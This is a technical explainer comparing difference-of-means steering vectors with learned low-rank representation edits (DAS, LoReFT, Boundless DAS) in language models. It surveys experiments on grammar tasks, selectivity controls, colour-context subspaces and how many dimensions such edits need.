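# Learned low-rank representation edits compared with difference-of-means steering vectors

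## How a mean-difference vector and a learned low-rank edit change a hidden state

Activation steering changes a language model's output by editing its internal state partway through the computation, while leaving its trained weights unchanged. Someone who wants a model to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer could use steering instead of prompting or retraining it. The simplest edit adds one fixed vector, which researchers obtain by subtracting one average internal state from another. Other edits have parameters that gradient descent fits to examples of the desired output. These trained edits often score higher, but the reason is less obvious because the two kinds of edit tend to differ in several ways besides training.

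### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors one layer at a time. Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023) has 32 layers and a d of 4,096. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, written h.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. The other part, a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes every token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, write a layer as two additions, which without the normalisation steps look like this:

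g = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h′ = g + MLP(g)

A hidden state h is a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token. An edit to h at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11 and to everything after it, which *VIAS* (2026) gives as the reason that editing the stream changes what the model does.

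The choice of edit usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022 with the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A direction is a unit vector u, and the dot product uᵀh is the coordinate of the hidden state h along it. If the hypothesis holds for politeness, for example, polite text has a larger coordinate along some u than rude text, and moving h along u should make the output more polite.

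A modest version of the linear representation hypothesis has plenty of support, since linear classifiers can detect many concepts in hidden states and adding single vectors changes behaviour. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists proposed counterexamples in which features form circles, fuzzy clusters or curved surfaces. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Steering with a single direction will therefore work for some concepts and not others, so each concept has to be tested.

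### The mean-difference vector

To find a direction for a concept, one collects some texts that have the concept and some that lack it, runs them all through the model, and records the hidden states at one layer. With n₊ hidden states h⁺ from the first set and n₋ hidden states h⁻ from the second, the mean-difference vector is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Papers also call it difference-in-means, DiffMean or contrastive activation addition. To steer, one adds a multiple of it to the hidden state:

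h → h + αv

The number α is the steering factor. A positive α promotes the concept, a negative one suppresses it, and a very large one degrades the text. Papers differ in how they compute v. Torop and colleagues record the hidden state only at the final token of each example. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *AXBENCH* benchmark for steering methods, average over all the tokens and rescale v to length one.

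Estimating the mean-difference vector doesn't take much data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, 150 pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the reference vector (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular).

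A stable mean-difference vector can still include unwanted features, because the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. They then computed a variant of the mean-difference vector, the average for the concept minus the average of all the class averages. This vector pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849. Its steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for a vector from balanced data. Removing the topic direction from the skewed vector raised its score to 0.583.

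### Overwriting coordinates in a subspace

Addition applies the same shift wherever h already is. The alternative is to set some of h's coordinates to new values. Pick r directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and stack them as the rows of a matrix R with r rows and d columns. Then Rh is the list of h's r coordinates in the subspace that those rows span. Let z hold the r new coordinates. The edit is

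h → h + Rᵀ(z − Rh)

The bracket is the difference between the new coordinates and the old ones, and Rᵀ maps that difference to a vector of d numbers. Because the rows of R are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so the edited state has coordinates Rh + (z − Rh) = z. The component of h perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change, because the edit adds only a combination of R's rows.

Suppose the first coordinate of a three-dimensional hidden state tracks the concept, and two inputs produce the states (2, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0). Adding the steering vector (2, 0, 0) gives (4, 1, 0) and (7, 1, 0). A low-rank edit with R = (1, 0, 0) and z = 4 sets the first coordinate to 4, so both states become (4, 1, 0). Addition shifts both states equally, so their first coordinates still differ by 3. The low-rank edit raises one by 2 and lowers the other by 1, which removes the difference and any information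 it carried.

Methods differ in where z comes from. Clamping sets z to a constant. Distributed alignment search (DAS) runs the model on a second text, takes the hidden state s, and sets z = Rs. Training chooses the R for which this swap has the expected effect on the output. LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT* (2024), computes z from h itself as z = Wh + b, where W has the same shape as R and b is a list of r numbers. Training fits R, W and b together.

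LoReFT can do more than overwrite coordinates. If W equals R, Wh and Rh cancel and the edit becomes h + Rᵀb, which adds a fixed vector, so training can produce a plain steering vector if that fits the examples best. If W is zero, the edit sets the coordinates in the subspace to b. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the new first coordinate is w times the old one plus b. Then w = 1 and b = 2 reproduce the shift, while w = 0 and b = 4 reproduce the overwrite. With w = 0.5 and b = 2, a coordinate of 2 becomes 3 and a coordinate of 5 becomes 4.5, so the gap between them narrows from 3 to 1.5. W can also use coordinates outside the subspace, in which case the edit changes one feature according to the value of another.

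The choice between shifting and overwriting can matter in practice, as a direct test on speech models shows. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) steered three text-to-speech models that generate audio token by token, much as a language model generates text. They computed one mean-difference direction, fast speech minus slow speech, and applied it both as a shift (addition) and as an overwrite (clamping) at the same nominal strength. At the slow extreme, addition made one of the models, Qwen3-TTS, run on without ending in 92% of its generations, with a word error rate of 86%. With clamping, every generation ended and the error rate was 8.6%, close to the unedited model's 6.6%.

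Their explanation is that each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so fixed pushes accumulate, whereas the clamp's correction shrinks to zero once the state reaches its target. At moderate settings, neither rule was better on all three models. Speaking rate also has an obvious target value, and a target is harder to choose for a feature like "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge".

### When extra rank makes a difference

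The rank of an edit is the number of independent directions in which it can change a hidden state. It would be natural to think that adding more vectors raises the rank. With fixed coefficients it doesn't. Take

h → h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

The last three terms are the same for every h, so their sum is a single vector, and adding that vector once gives an identical result. Adding (2, 0, 0) and then (0, 3, 0) is the same as adding (2, 3, 0). *First-Order Steering* (2026) makes use of this, combining the vectors for several behaviours by summing them. But it also means that a fixed addition at one layer has rank one, however many vectors went into it. (Vectors at different layers don't merge in this way, because the layers between them are not linear.)

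Extra directions make a difference only when their coefficients vary, either because a user adjusts several steering factors separately between requests or because the edit computes the coefficients from h. In the subspace edit, the coefficients are the entries of z − Rh, so they change from token to token even when z is constant.

The size of the subspace used to find a vector doesn't determine the rank of the edit. Xenos and colleagues' own method estimates a subspace, of 32 dimensions in one configuration, to filter confounds out of the averaged difference. It then adds one vector to the hidden state, so the edit still has rank one.

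Rank and dependence on the input are separate properties, since an edit can have a single fixed direction and a strength that varies with h. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, managed to pull the two apart. They were trying to reproduce, in a frozen model, the gains that reinforcement learning had given to a second copy of it. One trained vector per layer, the same for all inputs, recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. When they allowed themselves only a single layer, however, a fixed vector did well at low and middle depths and poorly near the output. So they replaced it with

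h → h + Bσ(Ah)

where A maps h to r numbers, σ squashes each of them to between 0 and 1, and the columns of B are r directions. At r = 1 the edit still has one direction, and only its strength varies from token to token. That alone improved the results at all four of the late layers they tried. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. Raising r to 16 helped further.

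In that setting, making the edit depend on the input helped even at rank one, and raising the rank helped further. This result applies to late layers. Cai and colleagues suggest that a constant shift in an earlier layer passes through more nonlinear layers, which can turn it into effects that vary with the context.

### Averaging or training

Computing a mean-difference vector takes labelled examples of both kinds and a forward pass over each. It takes no gradients, and the model's output plays no part in it. Training goes about things differently. It starts from an arbitrary vector (or from arbitrary R, W and b), inserts the edit, runs the model on a prompt x, and compares the model's predictions with a target answer y. The usual loss is

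L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with the edit in place while the model computes p. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss down through the frozen layers to the edit, and only the edit's own parameters change.

This loss needs answers that show the concept but no contrasting set, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they trained one vector in about a minute and a half, while a loss that compares pairs of answers took up to eight minutes. Averaging is faster, but it doesn't set α, which has to be chosen by generating and scoring answers at a range of strengths for every concept. Trained vectors have usually needed the same search, but Bao and colleagues avoid it by training α along with the direction.

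The deeper difference is what each procedure optimises. A direction that separates two sets of hidden states may not change the output. In Verdini and colleagues' speech models, a linear classifier could distinguish slow speech from fast at almost every layer, but only edits to a band of middle layers changed the speaking rate. A learned edit is trained directly on the output, so it can't fail in this way.

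Training can settle on any direction that lowers the loss, and there can be many. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors, forcing each set to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a benchmark of science questions, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%. A trained direction that works is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept along that direction.

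The survey by Wehner and colleagues cites one comparison in which averaging steered the sentiment of a text better than training did, and another in which training steered better on concrete topics.

Experiments usually include two baselines that don't edit hidden states directly: prompting and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Prompting puts a written request for the concept before the user's instruction. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to some of its weight matrices. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias term, so steering and changing weights are not entirely distinct. LoRA instead adds a matrix times the layer's input, so its contribution varies with the input, as LoReFT's does.

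### Four differences that comparisons mix

When an experiment sets a learned low-rank edit against a mean-difference vector, up to four things change between them:

1. Training: whether gradient descent or an average chose the direction.
2. Rank: how many independent directions the edit can use.
3. Dependence on the input: whether the change to h is the same for every h.
4. Place: which layers the edit acts on, and which tokens.

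The formulas don't show where an edit is applied. *ReFT* defines an edit as a function, a set of token positions and a layer. LoReFT as published edits a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt and no generated tokens, so it affects the answer mainly through later tokens attending to the edited ones. Steering usually adds the vector to every token in the prompt and the answer.

| Edit | New hidden state | Source of the direction | Rank | Change depends on h? | Usual tokens |
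|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | h + αv | averaging | 1 | no | all |
| Trained steering vector | h + αv | training | 1 | no | all |
| Clamp along u | h + (c − uᵀh)u | either | 1 | yes | varies |
| DAS | h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh) | training | r | yes, and on a second text | chosen positions |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | training | r | yes | a few in the prompt |

The first and last rows differ in every column when r is above one. If LoReFT beats a mean-difference vector, we can't tell from the score alone whether the gain comes from training, the extra directions, the varying strength or the choice of tokens. The first two rows make a much better comparison because, with the same layer, the same tokens and a well-chosen α for each, they differ only in training. Running one trained method at rank one and again at rank four likewise isolates the effect of rank. Few published comparisons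 isolate a single factor this way, so it is worth checking which of the four the experimenters held fixed in each.

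## Learned directions against mean differences on grammar tasks

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on English grammar tasks, including the mean difference and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction. They used every direction in the same rank-one edit. DAS changed the models' predictions far more than the mean difference did. In the larger models, though, the mean difference had the larger effect after they subtracted the effect each method had with meaningless labels.

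### Swapping part of a hidden state

DAS began as a tool for finding out how a network reaches its answers. For example, a model might continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Its hidden states presumably record somewhere whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can test a guess about where by running the model on both sentences, copying part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checking whether the verb changes. This is called an interchange intervention. The sentence whose run is edited is the base, and the sentence that supplies the new values is the source.

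The hard part is deciding what to copy. Earlier work copied individual neurons, meaning single entries of the hidden state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, gave a small example of how that can fail. Their network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden state has two entries:

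h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), so copying x₁ from the source to the base should change the base's answer from false to true. The base has the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94) and the source has (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ alone gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays false. The network stores x₁ separately, but along the direction u = (0.94, 0.34), not in a single entry. The base's coordinate along u is 0 and the source's is 1. Setting the base's coordinate to 1 gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

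In this network, averaging would find the same direction. Over all four possible inputs, the mean hidden state for x₁ = 1 minus the mean for x₁ = 0 is exactly (0.94, 0.34), because x₂ cancels out. A language model is not linear, however, and nothing guarantees that its averaged direction is the one that later layers use. DAS looks for directions that have the expected effect on the output:

1. Pick a base and a source, and work out what the model should answer for the base if the feature had the source's value. For the two sentences above, this counterfactual answer is "are".
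2. Run the model on the source and record the hidden state s at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run the model on the base and replace its hidden state h at that place with h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh). This is the subspace edit with z = Rs.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compute the loss, −log p(counterfactual answer).
5. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust R, keeping its rows at right angles and the model's weights frozen. Repeat with other pairs.

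Geiger and colleagues tested learned swaps on a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The best learned swaps produced the predicted answer every time, while the best swap of whole neurons did so 73% of the time.

### Choosing the rank

Training adjusts the rows of R but not their number, the rank. Geiger and colleagues set the rank by hand and compared a few values. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, accuracy was 88% with one dimension per feature, 97% with two and 100% with eight. Trying every possible rank isn't practical when hidden states have thousands of entries, so Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the rank trainable too and called the method Boundless DAS.

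In Boundless DAS, R is a full d × d rotation, which turns the hidden state into a list of d new coordinates. A trainable number b sets how far down the list the swap goes. A sharp cutoff would give no gradient for b, so coordinate k instead moves a fraction mₖ of the way from the base's value to the source's. For a single feature, the fraction is approximately

mₖ = σ((b − k)/β)

where σ squashes its input to between 0 and 1 and β sets how gradual the cutoff is. With b = 3 and β = 1, the second coordinate moves 73% of the way and the fourth moves 27%. With β = 0.1, the second moves almost all the way and the fourth hardly at all. Training lowers β step by step, and afterwards every fraction snaps to 0 or 1. The number of ones is the rank.

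Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of determining whether a price fell between two limits. In the successful runs, each feature (such as "the price is above the lower limit") took up 5–10% of the hidden state. The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so each yes-or-no fact used roughly 200 to 400 directions, far more than the low ranks tested in later sweeps.

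### The same rank-one edit for seven methods

Arora and colleagues fixed the rank at one. Their benchmark has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammar tests. Each task consists of pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in one feature, and the feature determines which of two words should come next. The author/authors pair belongs to a task on subject–verb agreement. Other tasks involve words like "any", which need a negative context, or sentences in which a comma changes the structure ("While the students dressed, the comedian ..."). For each task, they generated 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs and used each pair in both directions, which gave 400 training examples and 100 test examples.

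The grammar tasks were run on nine Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models were all trained on the same data in the same order, which makes it easier to study the effect of size.

With a direction u of length one, the edit is

h → h + (uᵀs − uᵀh)u

This is the DAS swap with a single row in R, and the methods differ only in how they choose u. DAS learns u in 100 training steps on the swap itself. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts from the hidden state which of the two words should follow, and its weight vector is used as u. The third choice of u is the mean difference between the two groups of sentences. The source sentence sets the strength of the swap, so there is no steering factor α to tune, and the experiment doesn't test the usual practice of adding the mean-difference vector at a fixed strength.

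The score is a log odds-ratio. If p is the model's probability before the edit and p* its probability after, the score for the author/authors pair is

log [ p(is)/p(are) × p\*(are)/p\*(is) ]

An edit that does nothing scores 0. If the model gives "is" ten times the probability of "are" before the edit, and the reverse after it, the score is log 100, or about 4.6. Arora and colleagues computed the score at every layer and at several positions in the sentence. They kept the best position's score for each layer and averaged these over the layers.

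All the methods therefore use the same rank, formula and set of candidate places, and differ only in how they find the direction. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, DAS scored 9.95, the probe 3.42, the mean difference 2.91 and a random direction 0.01. These scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the typical DAS swap changed the odds between the two words by a factor of about 21,000, and the typical mean-difference swap by about 18.

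Almost all of DAS's lead comes from optimising the model's output, rather than from training alone. The probe is also trained, but only on the hidden states and labels, and it gains only about 0.5 over the mean difference. A heavier penalty on the probe's weights lowered its score to 3.08, even closer to the mean difference. This fits a remark in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) that locating a concept and controlling it are different measurements. The paper cites work by Galeone and colleagues, who found that directions for detecting a concept are nearly perpendicular to directions for steering with it.

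### Effects larger than a full swap

DAS's lead over the mean difference varies widely between tasks. On the author/authors task, DAS scored 4.93, the probe 4.16 and the mean difference 3.44, so the mean difference reached about 70% of DAS's score without a trained direction. Most of DAS's lead in the average comes from other tasks, such as one of the comma tasks, where DAS scored 17.55 and the mean difference 0.95.

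Some of these scores look too good, because a swap along a single learned direction changes the prediction more than replacing the entire hidden state with the source's. Arora and colleagues tested the full replacement, which carries over everything the model represents at that token about the source sentence. It scored 4.56 on the author/authors task and 4.20 on average, less than half of the DAS average.

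DAS also scored well where the model can't do the task. The smallest Pythia model chooses correctly between "ever" and "never" only 38% of the time on one task, when guessing would give 50%. The mean difference scored 0.10 on that task and DAS scored 5.50. DAS seems unlikely to have located the model's mechanism for this choice, since the model hardly has one.

A single direction can do this by combining two components. The two sentences' hidden states differ along the first, and the second strongly affects the output even if the states don't differ along it. The swap picks up the difference through the first component and changes the output through the second. Later objections to learned subspaces focus on this possibility. The mean difference is much less vulnerable to it because it contains only components along which the two groups of sentences differ on average.

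### Arbitrary labels as a control

Researchers who trained probes had faced a similar problem. A probe can reach high accuracy because the hidden states contain the information, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the second possibility by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network did about equally well on the real task, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5.

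Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to swaps. Their control tasks keep the same sentences but replace the two target words with "dog" and "give". DAS then has to find a direction along which swapping the subject's number turns "dog" into "give", though no rule of English connects them. They subtracted the control score from the real score at each layer and position, then took the best position and averaged over layers as before.

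| Pythia model | DAS, score | Probe, score | Mean difference, score | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Mean difference, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 31M | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
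| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

At 6.9 billion parameters, the probe scores 3.79, the mean difference 2.85, and DAS 2.48. DAS beats the mean difference in all six models up to 1B but falls behind it in the three larger ones. It already falls behind the probe at 160M.

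The drop from 9.95 to 2.48 also puts a lower bound on the control scores. Selectivity is the largest difference between the real and control scores at any position, so it can't be smaller than the difference where the real score peaked. The control score must therefore have averaged at least 7.47 at those peaks. This means DAS could produce about three quarters of its effect with an arbitrary pair of words. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's outputs during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

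Model size probably matters because a longer hidden state offers more directions to search. The hidden state has 128 entries in the smallest Pythia model and 4,096 in the largest one tested. Geiger and colleagues had found a similar effect in networks with random weights. DAS failed on the small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input.

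The reversal appears in the average across tasks, but the individual tasks split almost evenly. In the largest model, DAS has the higher selectivity on 14 tasks and the mean difference on 15. DAS still leads on all ten tasks about misleading sentence structure and subordinate clauses. It loses on all four tasks with "any" or "ever", sometimes by a wide margin. On one of them, DAS has a score of 14.01 but a selectivity of 0.73, while the mean difference has a score of 6.10 and a selectivity of 6.37. So the table doesn't support a general rule that averaging finds more genuine features than DAS.

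### How far to trust selectivity

The control affects the two methods differently. Changing the labels to "dog" and "give" leaves every sentence in the same group, so the mean difference is the same vector as before. Its control score only measures that vector's effect on two unrelated words, whereas DAS trains a new direction specifically to change those words. The mean difference is therefore almost guaranteed a low control score, which shouldn't count in its favor.

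The choice of control words also affects the result. One task contrasts "What the young man did was", which "make" should follow, with "What the young man ate was", which "for" should follow. The probe's score there is 4.53 and its selectivity 10.39. Selectivity can exceed the score only if the control score is negative, so the swap moved the control words, "dog" and "give", in the wrong direction. This is probably because "give" is a verb, like "make", but replaced "for" in the control task. If the two control words had been assigned the other way round, the same swap would have looked unselective. Leaving out this task and its longer variant changes the averages at 6.9B to 2.76 for the mean difference and 2.51 for DAS, so the mean difference stays ahead, but by less.

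Control tasks drew similar doubts in their original setting, probing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best possible solver of Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective by this measure but the most selective by another test, and explains that the model under study may itself help with the random labels. The same applies to DAS. Any language model can produce the word "dog", so its hidden states are bound to contain directions that make "dog" more likely. Success on the control shows that DAS can find and use these directions, but doesn't show that the separate direction it learned for "is" and "are" is an artefact.

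How much this matters depends on what the direction is for. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) used rank-one DAS, citing its lead in CausalGym, to find where models store a grammatical feature. For that purpose, an effect that DAS can produce with any labels is a problem. DAS and the probe did largely agree about which words mattered at each layer on two tasks that Arora and colleagues studied closely, which is some reassurance. The problem matters less to someone who only wants to change the output, because being able to connect an input feature to an arbitrary word gives them extra control. For that use, the plain scores of 9.95 and 2.91 are the relevant ones.

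Newer benchmarks haven't settled how learned directions compare with mean differences. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared five baseline methods for locating a variable inside a model and found DAS the best overall. For the carried digit in addition, however, a learned selection of ordinary neurons in Gemma-2-2B averaged 33% accuracy across layers, against 31% for DAS. The five methods did not include the mean difference.

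A more direct check is to keep the learned direction and change the prompts, as Wu and colleagues did for Boundless DAS. In Alpaca, their swaps for the two price limits were 86% accurate, and still 83% accurate when they put irrelevant text before the instructions. They then trained Boundless DAS on a model of the same design with random weights. It found a subspace that made "dog" and "give" more likely there too, but accuracy fell to 0% on every test with changed prompts. Subspaces learned in trained models can fail such tests too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,024 pairs of arithmetic problems to learn subspaces for the carried digit in two versions of a model, and neither subspace worked reliably on held-out problems.

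CausalGym has no comparable test, since its test sentences come from the same templates as its training sentences. Its score also depends only on the probabilities of two candidate words. An edit that made "are" a thousand times more likely than "is" would score well even if the model gave nearly all of its probability to a third word that made no sense in the sentence. A higher score is therefore only weak evidence that a method steers better in practice, where the model has to write whole answers that stay fluent and on topic.

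## How many dimensions a learned subspace needs, and when it fails

CausalGym fixed the rank at one, so it didn't test whether more directions would help. In the experiments below that vary the rank, learned edits controlled simple features with one to five directions. The number needed depends on how widely the edit has to work. For the carried digit in addition, training produced no usable subspace.

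### Choosing between two colours

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies texts in which an object has different colours in different contexts, such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces, which also include beliefs, dreams, memories and hypothetical situations. When the text mentions the cup again, a linear classifier can still recover both colours from the hidden state. Steele and colleagues looked for a subspace that determines which colour the model uses.

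They applied the DAS swap at the token for the object, with a painting text as the source. The flip rate is the share of held-out items on which the model then gives the painting's colour. The texts for this test describe a single context and don't repeat the colour near the end, because the model could otherwise copy it from there. In their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, they edited layer 34 of 36, which an earlier scan had picked out as the most effective. One training run gave these results:

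| Swap | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.583 |
| Mean difference, rank 1 | 0.583 |
| Learned, rank 1 | 0.883 |
| Learned, rank 2 | 0.967 |
| Learned, rank 4, 8 or 16 | 1.000 |

The first row is surprising because a swap along one random direction should barely change a hidden state, and in CausalGym it scored 0.01. Steele and colleagues explain that a full-strength swap leaks the painting's colour through any direction. They rightly count only the margin above the random-direction score, but that score also means that more than half of the flips have little to do with the choice of direction. The mean difference does no better than a random direction.

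The second and third rows have the same rank, formula and place, so they differ only in training, which adds 0.30. Going from rank one to rank four adds another 0.12, which probably overstates the value of extra rank, because this run scored at the bottom of the range for learned rank one. Over three runs, learned rank one averaged 0.96, against 0.59 for the mean difference and 0.56 for a random direction. In Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, a single learned direction reached 1.00, while the rank-one baselines reached 0.58 and 0.70. Steele and colleagues ran each of these two models only once, but training mattered more than rank on this task in all three models.

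They also tried ordinary steering, adding the mean-difference vector to the hidden state at the best of several strengths, which flipped 48% of the answers. They then tested 20 random directions of the same length, with the same choice of strengths for each. These flipped between 16% and 58%, so the mean-difference vector did no better than chance. Several draws were important because random directions varied widely. At one layer, three of them gave flip rates between 2% and 57%, so comparing against only one could have made the steering vector look either very effective or useless.

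### More contexts, more directions

One direction was enough in Pythia when the edit had to handle only one kind of context. Steele and colleagues then trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as hypothetical situations, and applied it unchanged to other kinds, such as beliefs and past events. They scored this transfer on a scale where 0 means the edit works no better than a random subspace of the same rank, and 1 means it works as well on the new kind of context as on the kind it was trained on.

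At rank eight, the transfer score was 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3, and rank four came within 0.06 of these values. At rank two, the score fell by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia but did not fall in Falcon3. So Pythia needed one direction for a single context and about four for the whole family. A sweep that tests a subspace only on its own training task would not show this difference.

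The random rank-eight subspaces flipped 28–38% of answers, fewer than a single random direction did in the first experiment. This is another sign that the random baseline depends on the set-up.

A subspace that fully controls what a model reports about a feature may not control what the model infers from that feature. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen a sorting rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained on the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed who received the object. A second subspace, trained on the recipient, changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. In Falcon3, however, the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

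### Why one effective direction doesn't settle the rank

Changing a behaviour by adding a single vector doesn't show that the model stores the concept along a single direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the concept of correctness, meaning whether the answer the model is processing is true.

They trained a linear classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Then they added the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length one, to every token at layer 20 of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On 617 held-out questions, the error rate was 56% without steering. It rose to 61% at a steering factor of −5 and fell to 52% at +5, a total swing of 9.1 points. Random directions moved it by 0.8 points and directions perpendicular to the classifier's by 0.3. Across six models, the swing ranged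 from 2.8 to 10.0 points. (The vector came from a trained classifier, so these numbers don't tell us how well a mean difference would have steered.)

A direction that steers a model's answers may not be the only one the model uses. Suppose a model answers correctly when either of two coordinates is above 1, and incorrectly otherwise. Steering the first coordinate up to 2 always gives a correct answer, even though the second matters just as much. Copying coordinates from a source input to a base input can reveal the second coordinate's role. If the base has the state (0, 2) and the source has (0, 0), copying the first coordinate doesn't change the answer, which becomes incorrect only when the second is copied.

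Erasure tests have the same limitation. They remove a direction from the hidden state and check whether a classifier can still detect the concept. Detection fell to chance in all five models that Cho and colleagues tested. But for a yes-or-no label, removing one well-chosen direction is in theory enough to stop every linear classifier from detecting the concept, however many dimensions carry the information.

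Cho and colleagues trained DAS at ranks from 1 to 32 on five models. The best rank was 1 for GPT-2 Large, 3 for Llama-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and 5 for the smallest GPT-2. They conclude that the effect fits in at most five dimensions, at least in these models and at the one layer they tested in each.

This bound is less certain than it sounds, because the scores hardly depend on the rank. They fall by 0.009 to 0.034 between the best rank and rank 32, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With differences this small, another sample of questions could easily change which rank scores best. The decline at rank 32 may also be weak evidence about the model, since a larger subspace has more parameters to fit and copies more unrelated content from the source.

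The number of dimensions needed may also depend on the dataset. A classifier trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average over three other question sets, which is close to guessing, even though each set had its own correctness signal. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the best direction was almost perpendicular to TruthfulQA's, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. Five dimensions could therefore be enough to capture correctness on TruthfulQA but too few to capture it in general, much as one direction in Pythia was enough for a single context but not for all of them.

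### No usable subspace for the carried digit

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes an attempt to change a carry while a model works through a four-digit addition in writing. The experiment used two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in post-training and the finished model. Nothing carries into the tens column in 2143 + 3324 = 5467, but a 1 does in 5128 + 1359 = 6487. Copying the carry from the second problem into the first should change only the tens digit, turning 5467 into 5477.

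Boundless DAS learned a subspace of 2,137 dimensions in the early version and 2,102 in the finished one, about half of the 4,096 available. In Alpaca, the successful subspaces had taken up 5–10% of the hidden state. Yet the swap produced the predicted answer for one of 64 held-out pairs of problems in the early version (1.6%) and eight in the finished one (12.5%).

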